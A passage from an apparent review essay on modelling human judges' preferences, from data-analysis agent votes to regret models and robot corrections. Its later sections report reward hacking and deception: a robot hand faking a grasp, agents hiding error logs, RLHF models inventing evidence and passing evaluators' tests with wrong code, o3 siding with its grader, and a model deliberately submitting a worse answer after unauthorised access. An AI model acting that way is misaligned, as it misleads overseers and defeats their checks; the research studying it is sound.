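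A preference for completeness is consistent with the weights on running time, tables and files. In a task about health spending, for example, the winning analysis got credit for adding models of individual countries to a single overall regression. Figures had the largest weight, yet fewer than a third of these votes mentioned charts. This may be because users treated an extra chart as part of a more complete analysis.

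Accuracy is harder to compare because none of the nine features measures it. If accurate analyses also tend to have more tables, some of the weight on tables is due to accuracy. A tick for "more accurate" is only the user's opinion, and a user who has not checked the calculations may base that opinion on how careful the report looks.

Despite the low figure for "faster", some users stopped an analysis that was still running after the other had finished, and 80.6 per cent of those stops came within ten minutes. The weight on running time comes from completed comparisons, so it may understate how much people dislike waiting.

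### Better charts against better analysis

Sun and colleagues also had three AI models judge 500 of the pairs. Each agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7 per cent of these pairs, compared with an average of 56.7 per cent for the AI judges. The AI judges chose the analysis with more tool calls more often than users did, and they emphasised validation and statistical support more in their explanations.

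In 37 pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5 per cent), while the three AI judges chose it in 78.4, 67.6 and 78.4 per cent. In one of the wider disagreements, over a survival analysis, the user preferred the report with the stronger charts. All three AI judges preferred the other report, and two of them explained that it dealt properly with people whose outcome was still unknown when the data ended. That report also did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

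This result is worrying, but 37 pairs are very few. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 57 per cent, and users may have been choosing the more correct report about half the time. The 500 pairs may not be typical either. Across all 2,038 pairs, users chose the report with more figures only 57.2 per cent of the time, and a random sample of 500 would rarely differ from that by 12 points.

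The AI judges also decided which report was more correct, so their high scores partly reflect agreement with their own judgments. But they voted against the report they had judged more correct in 8 to 12 of the 37 pairs, which suggests that their votes also reflected a trade-off. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also among the models users were comparing.

Users may have had good reasons for their choices. They knew their own data and what they needed from it, and a clear figure can reveal an outlier or a wrong unit that a table of coefficients would hide. If a report was less correct only because it lacked a caveat, but its better figures were what let the user understand the result, it may have been the more useful report. The votes do not show how often this happened.

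Experts with plenty of time also respond to presentation. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare work from their own occupations, such as slide decks and spreadsheets, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing AI model, stood out for its layout and formatting. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, although it stood out for accuracy. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points when it was told to check its files more carefully, but the instructions covered correctness as well as layout, so formatting may not explain the whole gain. Some of the formatting errors were also more than cosmetic, since black squares had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs.

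Such votes are easier to interpret when people judge each quality separately, because a single vote mixes those judgments. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), bankers made separate choices for formatting, accuracy and overall quality. In comparisons between two strong models, a score based on experts' checklists matched the bankers' choices on accuracy much better than their choices on formatting.

### Work that people can see

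A chatbot experiment gives better evidence that presentation itself changes how people judge an answer. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used votes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. When a model had already answered the same question, the site chose at random between having the model write a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing a stored answer all at once.

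The researchers found 265 texts that had appeared gradually to some visitors and all at once to others. These texts won 57 per cent of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29 per cent when they appeared all at once. Visitors who saw them all at once also called them less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect. Ticks for "more complete" and "more accurate" in DSArena could therefore partly reflect how the work was presented.

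Visitors may have taken the gradual display as a sign of effort, or they may have found the text easier to follow; the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Waiting alone does not seem to explain the effect, because answers that appeared more slowly than usual won no more often. But in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people found answers less thoughtful after a 2-second delay than after 9 to 20 seconds. They may have read the longer delay as a sign of thinking, much as the viewers judged a typist's effort by the time taken.

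Citations also make an answer look well researched, and researchers can check whether they support it. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compared chatbots that search the web, users rewarded irrelevant citations (a weight of 0.27) almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). The voters in *SciArena* (2025) were researchers comparing answers to scientific questions, and they rewarded supporting citations (0.155) but not irrelevant ones.

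*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, controlling for the answers' length and content and the variety of their sources. With these controls, one standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8. The weight of a feature therefore depends on who is judging and on what else is in the statistical model. DSArena's weight on figures has the same limitation, and it does not distinguish figures that support a conclusion from those that only fill a page.

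### How the agent got there

A good result can come from a poor process. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, studied agents that fix bugs in software, which benchmarks usually score by whether the repaired program passes its tests. They labelled each step as exploring, editing, checking or bookkeeping. They then compared each run with a map of at least five other successful runs on the same bug. Part of the resulting quality score is coherence:

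coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions).

Moving from reading code to editing it is a forward move, and returning from testing to reading is a backtrack. A run of ten transitions, with six forward moves, two backtracks and two blind retries, scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Of 1,136 successful fixes, 122 (10.7 per cent) fell below the cut-off and counted as "lucky passes". In 42 of these, the agent kept trying until something worked, and in 41 it made a partial fix that still passed the tests. Another 19 were short fixes that the agent never checked, and 5 involved excessive exploration. In one of those 5, the agent fixed the bug and passed the tests by step 43, then explored for 57 more steps, often rereading the same directories. The remaining 15 were valid but unusual solutions. If they aren't counted as lucky passes, the share falls to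 9.4 per cent.

The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 per cent across models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate of eight models but ranked sixth for the quality of its successful runs. These figures depend on the researchers' formula and cut-off. People helped validate the labels for individual steps, but nobody asked them which runs they approved of.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, did ask people, but about one criterion only. Their agents booked taxis for simulated customers in Chinese. Annotators compared two successful conversations about the same request and judged which had fewer avoidable detours, ignoring tone and politeness. The researchers counted only effort beyond what human helpers had typically needed for the task, and fitted the cost

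C = 0.12 × extra tool calls + 0.24 × extra messages to the customer.

An extra message therefore counted against an agent about twice as much as an extra tool call. With everything else equal, an agent that sent two extra messages would lose about 62 per cent of the time.

On new tasks, this cost function predicted 90.6 per cent of choices when the number of extra messages differed. When only tool calls differed, it was right half the time, because annotators chose the conversation with fewer calls in 11 pairs and the one with more in the other 11. Two annotators who judged nearly the same set of pairs agreed on 78 per cent of them, so they were not choosing at random. They evidently noticed something that a count misses, such as whether a call repeated a failed search or checked that the pick-up point was right. The evidence comes from one service and mostly from one annotator per pair,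 and only 75 of the new pairs had a clear winner.

DSArena users favoured longer runs, while RideWay's annotators penalised extra work. The two groups were answering different questions, since RideWay's annotators had instructions to look for waste and DSArena's users chose whatever they preferred. The extra work also affected people differently. An extra question about an address makes the customer answer again, but an extra regression takes only the user's time and may add something to the report.

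Showing people the agent's steps does not guarantee that they will judge the process well. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) collected 109 votes from 98 people on agents that carried out tasks on websites. Voters saw each agent's final answer, a list of its steps and an animation of the browser. They rated DeepSeek-R1 highest, although it was the only one of the five models that could not see images of the page.

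In a separate test with 80 tasks on the BBC's website, R1 never noticed the privacy banner covering part of the page, but it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model. Voters may have been impressed by an agent that confidently reported success. R1 may also have done well on the voters' tasks, since it could read a page's underlying code, where text can be readable even if a banner covers it on screen. Its lead could also be chance, since there were so few votes. Nobody voted on the BBC tasks, so we can't tell from the study whether people would have caught the mistake.

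### Smooth, efficient and clear

Efficiency has the closest counterpart in agents' work. RideWay's comparison with human helpers, like the obstacle in the films of reaching hands, shows how much effort the situation required. The unexplained tool call resembles the robot's swerve around a wet patch the viewer could not see.

Backtracking is a rough counterpart to jerk, but its value depends on what the agent has just learned, while jerk can be calculated from the movement alone. For example, a programmer who returns to the code after a failed test is doing the right thing. AGENTLENS partly allows for this by not counting steps as waste if they also appear in the successful runs it uses for comparison. The work covered here does not test whether people who watch agents dislike backtracking.

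Clarity means something different for a report than for a robot's movement. A legible reach reveals the robot's goal early, but the user of a data-analysis agent already knows the goal, having chosen it. The user needs to know what the agent found and whether to trust it, and figures and tables can help with both. Sun and colleagues suggest staged delivery, in which the agent provides a short first report and continues working. This would be closer to a legible reach, because the user could see where the analysis was heading and redirect it.

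Judging a report differs from judging motion mainly because a report is separate from the work it describes. An agent can add figures to a report without improving the analysis, whereas a robot can't make its reach look smoother to someone beside it without changing the reach. Readers may also have to judge whether a report is correct from the same features that make it attractive, while someone watching a reach can see whether the hand gets to the cup. Figure counts are therefore risky to reward if developers train agents on such votes, as Sun and colleagues propose. To measure how much figures alone matter, researchers could write two reports of the same analysis that differ only in their figures and ask users to choose between them.

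## Paired clips from a delivery game: fitting a model of the judge

When people vote on reports, nobody knows exactly what they want, so researchers can't check whether a fitted cost function is right. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, W. Bradley Knox, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoided this problem with a simple video game. They taught people how the game awards points, then asked them to choose between short clips of play. Because the researchers knew the scoring, they could calculate what competing models of the judge predicted for each pair and compare that with people's choices.

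In the game, a delivery van moves one cell at a time around a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Any other move loses 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. A roadblock takes away another point, and a coin adds one. The instructions gave these values in dollars and told people that the aim was to make as much money as possible. After practising on several maps, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

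### Points earned and points thrown away

The usual model in preference learning assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return, the total number of points earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge it by its regret, which is how far the clip falls short of the best possible play. If chance plays no part in the game,

regret = V(start) − [points in the clip + V(end)],

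where V is the most points a player could still earn from a given position. The best play has a regret of zero, and anything worse has a positive regret. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for guessing a robot's goal contains the same quantity, as the extra cost of the robot's route compared with the most direct one.

Suppose a game takes away one point per step until the player reaches the goal, and the player starts five steps from it, so V(start) is −5. In clip A, the player takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In clip B, the player takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, for a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips earn −2 points, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model puts the difference of 4 in regret into the logistic function and predicts that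 people will choose clip A 98 per cent of the time.

The models can also predict opposite choices. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another that scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. Only the second car has lost points by the end of its clip, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first. The regret model predicts that they will prefer the second, because that car has made the best of a bad position while the first has driven into one.

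In games of chance, regret compares each decision with the best one available before anyone knows the outcome. Buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high partial return, but it still has regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

### Which model fits better

The researchers recruited 143 people and kept the answers of 50. They dropped 58 who did badly in a quiz about the game and 35 who preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. This left 1,812 answers, some of which were "same".

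The researchers scored each model by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each answer. A lower score, or loss, means a better fit. They fitted each model to nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The last column of the table converts each loss back into a probability, roughly the chance the model assigned to the answer a person chose.

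| Model of the judge | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| Weighted blend | 0.548 | 0.58 |

The regret model improved on the coin toss by about 1.6 times as much as the partial return model did. None of the models predicted individual answers well, partly because the researchers had deliberately picked many pairs for which partial return and regret predict different answers. The models also don't allow for ties, so even a perfect model has a loss of 0.693 when the answer is "same".

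The weighted blend scores a clip by

0.34 × points in the clip + 0.32 × V(end) − 0.18 × V(start).

Partial return gives V(end) and V(start) no weight, while regret gives all three terms weights of equal size. People therefore seem to have cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about the points it earned on the way, but to have allowed for its starting position only about half as much as regret does. For the two clips in the example, the blend gives a difference of 0.32 × 4 = 1.28 and predicts that people will choose clip A 78 per cent of the time. The earlier figure of 98 per cent counted each point of regret in full, which assumed more consistent choices than real players made.

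A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Among pairs whose clips differed by exactly one point, or by exactly two, people still tended to choose the clip that improved the van's position more.

The exclusions may have helped the regret model. A viewer can judge regret only by recognising good play, and the researchers had removed nearly two-thirds of the participants, largely for not understanding the game. But they had also designed the game so that the best move was hard to find from most positions, which should have hurt the regret model. Because the experiment told people what to value, it shows how people turn a scoring system they know into choices, but gives little evidence of what they would value in a robot or a report.

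### What the wrong model infers

The choice of model matters when inferring the scoring from people's choices. Suppose all the clips are equally long, and the game gives a point for every step instead of taking one away. Both clips in a pair would gain the same number of points, so the partial-return model would predict the same choices as before, even though the best strategy would now be never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues therefore added pairs in which one clip ended early, to give partial return a fairer test. The regret model does not need such pairs, because changing the best strategy also changes which clips have regret.

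*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret but the researcher assumes they judge by partial return. In the example, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. The researcher would therefore infer rewards of 0 and −2 for these steps, although the game deducts one point for each. The better move still gets the higher number, but the numbers measure the quality of each decision rather than the points it earns.

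Comparing complete runs can avoid the conflict. In a game without chance, if two runs start in the same place and continue until the game ends, both models favour the run with more points, because nothing remains to be won or lost. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for comparisons of whole trajectories for this reason. But people then have to watch more before each choice.

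### Changing the judge to suit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to judge clips the way the model assumes, rather than look for a model that fits people better. In one experiment they showed people each clip's partial return or regret without telling them to use it. In another they taught people to calculate one of these quantities and choose by it. They also tested whether this training carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different scoring. The last experiment in the table changed only the wording of the question.

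The table gives the share of choices that matched each model's prediction, first for people the researchers had not tried to influence and then for people they had steered towards that model.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Matching partial return | Matching regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people to use it | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
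| Trained people, then changed the game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every row, regret matched more of the uninfluenced choices than partial return did, which supports the result from 2022. Regret also left less room for improvement. Displaying a number had a large effect, but researchers can do this only when they already know the true scoring, and then they don't need to infer it from people's choices.

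The training results are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers also changed the question for the trained groups. They asked one group which path had "the highest score so far" and the other which had the highest possible final score, so the results mainly show that people could follow these instructions. The groups may also have differed in other ways. The researchers excluded and replaced 9 of 19 people in each of the control and partial-return groups for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group.

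People did not necessarily agree with the rule they followed. On a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed", those trained on partial return rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. In the spaceship game, people followed the partial-return rule in 86 per cent of their choices but rated their agreement with it at 4.8. People trained on regret agreed with their rule more, at 6.6, but found it harder to concentrate and thought they were worse at the calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning regret and then a second game tired them.

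The reworded questions were about "better immediate outcomes" and "better decision-making", and only the first had a significant effect. With the second, the regret model's probabilities fitted very slightly better, but the share of matching choices fell by about one point.

A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. One group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers hoped would make people give credit for lucky outcomes. Their choices instead moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The researchers had voted among themselves to choose the wordings in the main experiment, and this result suggests that testing a question is better than relying on experts' intuitions about it.

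Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that their methods change only how people turn their values into answers, not the values themselves. That is plausible in a game where everyone has learned the same scoring. But an implicit cost function is whatever best explains people's answers, so it depends partly on the question they were asked. If one group judges immediate outcomes and another judges decisions, fitting the same model to both could produce different cost functions even if both groups want the same thing.

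So a better fit is not always better evidence of what people want. Training people made their choices agree with partial return much more often, although many of them had doubts about the rule. A researcher who saw only the fit would think the model had become more accurate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking several questions and combining the answers. For example, judgements of outcomes could show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgements of decisions could show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

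### The moment when someone steps in

People standing beside a robot can also show disapproval by taking hold of its arm. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, studied what the timing of such a correction reveals. Their model estimates, for each moment of a planned motion, the probability that the person will have stepped in by then. It makes this prediction from seven features of the motion:

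- how well the robot's direction matches a smooth path to the goal
- how far its position is from that path
- whether it is heading straight for the goal
- how steadily it keeps its direction
- how far it still has to go
- how legible its motion is
- how much its latest step has lengthened the whole journey

The last feature is the regret of a single step, measured in distance. A step along the shortest route has zero regret, while a step directly away from the goal has a regret of twice its length.

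The model can also infer the goal from the timing of a correction. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup towards the right of a table, and the person grabs its arm after one second. The model might give a correction at about that moment a probability of 0.30 if the cup belonged on the left and 0.05 if it belonged on the right. If both places seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the cup belongs on the left is now 0.30/0.35, or 86 per cent, before the person has moved the arm.

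In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the robot guessed the goal better when it used timing as well as where the person took hold of the arm and which way they first pushed. Timing added little to a precise estimate based on where the person let go, presumably because by then the person had already shown the robot where to go.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* turns 876 corrections from 120 people into pairwise preferences. Some pairs rank the corrected motion above what the robot was about to do, on the assumption that people preferred it. Others compare moments before the correction. One version assumes that the person's opinion of the robot fell steadily until they stepped in, so it ranks each moment below the one before. Another allows the opinion to rise to a peak first, for a robot that starts well and then goes wrong.

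The paper fits these pairs with a model like Bradley–Terry, but with the normal distribution in place of the logistic function, as in Thurstone's account. Pairs from the corrected motion were especially good for inferring the goal, while pairs from the motion before the correction were good for predicting when people would step in. Using both kinds worked well for both purposes, even for people whose corrections the researchers had left out of the training data. The earlier motion should help to predict the timing of corrections if people react to how the motion develops.

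People's opinion of the robot also affects when they correct it. In an earlier study, Wang and colleagues found that people tended to step in sooner when a robot seemed more competent, and sometimes corrected it unnecessarily. Mistakes may stand out more when the robot has been doing well. An early correction need not mean that the motion was worse, so a model that leaves out the person's opinion of the robot could infer a high cost for motion that people would have accepted from a less competent robot.

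### Where the models break down

Most of these models add up a score for each step, and many compute that score as a weighted sum of features. The delivery game suits them because its designers made its scoring a sum. Real judges may use thresholds, as half of those in the kidney interviews did, and Kitch and Shah showed that a linear fit to such judges can put their criteria in the wrong order. People may also judge a whole experience largely by its most striking moment and its end, which is the idea behind the version with a peak. A simple total can't represent that, because it counts every moment alike.

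The correction study therefore fits a non-linear function, which can represent a threshold beyond which a feature suddenly matters. The function also worked for new people, which suggests that such functions can capture something judges share. But a flexible function has no single weight for roughness or distance, so it is harder to say what a judge cares about, even when the predictions are good.

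Careless answers do not seem to explain the poor fit in the delivery game. Some researchers allow for carelessness by assuming that people answer a fixed share of questions at random. Knox and colleagues added this assumption to all three of their models and fitted the share to the data, but the losses stayed the same to three decimal places. They had already removed the least attentive people, so the assumption might still help with a group that had not been screened this way.

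The regret model also requires viewers to know the best possible play, at least roughly. Someone watching a chess grandmaster or an unfamiliar robot may have no idea what that would be. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) propose a model between partial return and regret. It adds the points in the clip to the points that the viewer expects this particular agent to earn afterwards. The viewer only has to guess how the agent will carry on, not know the best play.

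In the earlier example, suppose the viewer of clip B expects the player to turn round at once and walk the seven steps to the goal. Clip B then scores −2 − 7 = −9 and clip A scores −5, which gives a 98 per cent chance that the viewer chooses clip A, the same as with regret. If the viewer concludes from clip B that the player is lost and will need 20 more steps, clip B scores −22, and the viewer is almost certain to choose clip A. A viewer who thinks the player in clip B is deliberately fetching something useful might prefer clip B.

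Assmus and colleagues also calculate how long clips should be if viewers guess the future badly. Their formula multiplies the error in the viewer's guess by γ^(L−1), where L is the number of steps in the clip and γ is a number below 1 that makes later points count for less. With γ at 0.95, the multiplier is 0.81 for a 5-step clip and 0.08 for a 50-step one. Judgments of longer clips therefore depend less on guesswork, but a viewer with limited time can compare fewer of them. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the viewing time available.

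A system trained with this method outperformed three alternatives on the longest versions of three simulated robot tasks. But a computer generated all the preferences in those tasks by applying the proposed model to the true rewards, so the experiments do not show that people judge this way. People's choices in the delivery game give some reason to doubt that they do, because the model ignores where clips start, even when the two clips start in different places, while people adjusted for the starting point about half as much as regret would require.

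That figure of one-half may be misleading, because it comes from pooling 50 people's answers. Knox and colleagues call the assumption that different people's preferences can simply be combined "convenient-but-flawed". Everyone may have made half the allowance for the starting position, or half the people may have made the full allowance and the rest none. We would need a new model of the judge in the first case, but could use two existing ones in the second. Fitting the blend to each person separately could show which is right, although with about 36 usable answers per person, the individual weights would be rough.

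## A simulated hand that only seemed to grasp: what training on approval produces

People's choices between short clips can be used to train an agent, and also to test a model of the judge. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to perform simulated robot movements and play Atari games by having people compare clips one to two seconds long.

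Training ran in a loop. The agent acted, at first at random, and the system gave a person pairs of clips to choose between, favouring pairs on which several versions of the reward model disagreed. The researchers fitted the reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answered at random. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the agent to earn more of the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplied new clips. On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 human choices nearly matched training on the true reward.

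OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a simulated figure that learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for backflips by hand. That reward produced a backflip too, but they found it "a lot less elegant", so the person's choices may have conveyed something about style that the handwritten reward left out.

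### How a false grasp won approval

In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object.

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture. A hand anywhere on the line from the camera to the object covers the same spot, so a hand that touches the object can look much like one held well in front of it. Training probably went wrong in these steps:

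1. The hand moved about at random, and judges preferred clips in which it seemed to reach the object.
2. In some of those clips the hand was merely in front of the object, but the judges could not tell.
3. The reward model learned to give a high score to anything that looked like a grasp.
4. Blocking the view is easier than gripping, so reinforcement learning settled on that.
5. Judges saw new clips of apparent grasps and went on approving them.

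The robot that moved a spoon behind a person's head failed for a different reason: its reward model did not match people's preferences, and anyone watching would have objected. Christiano and colleagues found that asking people for new choices throughout training stops an agent from exploiting such flaws. But new choices do not help when the judges are mistaken, because the judges repeat the same mistake.

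OpenAI dealt with the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped judges estimate depth. The learning method stayed the same. But somebody had to notice the false grasp first, and the lines would not reveal a hand that gripped too hard.

### Judges who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens in general when judges have a partial view. In their model, a judge sees part of a trajectory, forms a belief about the rest and judges by the value they expect. Let G be the true value of a trajectory and G_obs the value the judge expects. Then

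overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs).

Ordinary preference learning treats the judge's expectation as the truth, so with enough data it produces the agent that looks best. Lang and colleagues compare this agent with the one that really is best, and define two failures:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent looks better than the best agent does, and judges overestimate it more.
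- **Overjustification:** the agent is worse than the best agent, but judges underestimate it less. It gives up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that at least one of these failures must occur when the agent that looks best to the judge is worse than the best agent, and the best agent looks worse to the judge. The proof assumes that a given state always looks the same to the judge. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

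In one example, an agent installs drivers, which is worth 1 point, and then tries to install a software package called CUDA. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success brings the total to 11, and failure brings it to −4. The agent can also hide any error message, which lowers the total after a failure to −5 because the user would rather know.

The judge reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (worth −5) or never tried (worth 1). The judge therefore values a hidden failure at −2, the average of the two.

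| What the agent does | Success | Failure, true value | Failure, as judged | Average, true | Average, as judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs errors | 11 | −4 | −4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Hides errors | 11 | −5 | −2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on this judge's choices produces an agent that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. The judge would prefer open logging only if they were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log means a hidden failure.

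A more suspicious judge can lead the agent to act against its task just to show that it has nothing to hide, which is overjustification. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and the judge is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should now stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, but the judge would value the silent log at −4.4. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, and the judge values it correctly, so training produces an agent that makes the attempt. A data-analysis agent that pads its report to prove it did the work would be doing something similar.

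One remedy is to give the learning method a model of what the judge believes. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases like these. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that used the judge's exact beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had been set to hide errors, so the method could not work out a separate value for each from the judge's choices. Real judges' beliefs are also unknown and differ from person to person.

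### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The false grasp was one observation and the CUDA example is a calculation, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training on human judgements.

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers knew the correct answers and paid the evaluators more for correct judgments.

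They trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a reward model fitted either to people's judgements of such arguments or to general votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing two very simple tests, which stood in for the checks people make. The table shows how people's judgements changed.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
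|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's errors had become more persuasive. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training.

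After training, the question-answering model gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the program written before training. The new programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on testing.

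Evaluators spent slightly longer on the new programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they hadn't simply become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, correctness improved and people were misled far less often. This suggests that the approval signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. The models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming result is also based on ten students and was only just statistically significant.

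### Models that side with their grader

The robot hand only had to find by chance a position that earned reward, and it could do this without representing its judges. Researchers have recently asked whether language models can learn the more general strategy of working out what will earn reward and doing it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, while the other's reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

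| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would show the opposite pattern. The researchers also set the grader's preferences against those of users and developers on harmless matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained and that had learned to cheat on tests. These versions shifted their behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the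 original model.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures don't describe the released model. The grader was also a program rather than a person. The finding is still relevant to human approval, because a reward model trained on people's choices is an automated grader too.

Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from other companies' models. In one case, reported by Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The false grasp relied on one camera angle, but a model that can reason about how its work will look could exploit a weakness that no judge has shown in training.

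### A procedure for forecasting

If the judges' weights favoured the false grasp from the start, a researcher might have predicted it before training the hand. A full forecast would take five steps:

1. Measure features of the behaviour, including task success.
2. Fit the weights that best explain the judges' choices.
3. Search for the behaviour that scores highest under those weights.
4. Check whether that behaviour fails at the task.
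5. Train a system on the real choices and see whether it behaves as predicted.

Suppose judges give a clip 2 points if the hand covers the object in the picture and subtract 0.25 for every second the hand takes. They give nothing for touching the object, because they cannot see whether the hand touches it. Once the white lines let them see contact, they give 1 point for it.

| Behaviour | Covers the object | Touches the object | Seconds | Score without lines | Score with lines |
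|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real grasp | yes | yes | 3 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| False grasp | yes | no | 1 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The fitted function would have predicted both the problem and the effect of the remedy, but only if the researcher had measured contact, even though contact has no weight in the function at first. Without that measurement, the false grasp would look like a quick, successful grasp.

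The forecast also has to allow for how the agent learns. The agent may never try the highest-scoring behaviour. It can also learn something other than what earned the reward. In an experiment that Højmark and colleagues cite, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right. And if a model acts on what it has read about its grader, weights fitted to past choices may not predict what it does when that information changes.

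### Finding the criteria in preference data

Researchers usually choose the features themselves, as Sun and colleagues did when they counted figures and tables in reports. Movva, Milli and colleagues automated this step for seven datasets of choices between chatbot answers in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025).

The method converts each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder describes each difference using about four out of 32 possible features. A language model writes a description of each feature from examples, such as "uses emojis", and another model checks the description against new pairs. A logistic regression then estimates how much each feature affects an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held fixed.

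The readable features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model averaged 0.766, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The features therefore capture about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The rest could include the weakness that an agent would exploit.

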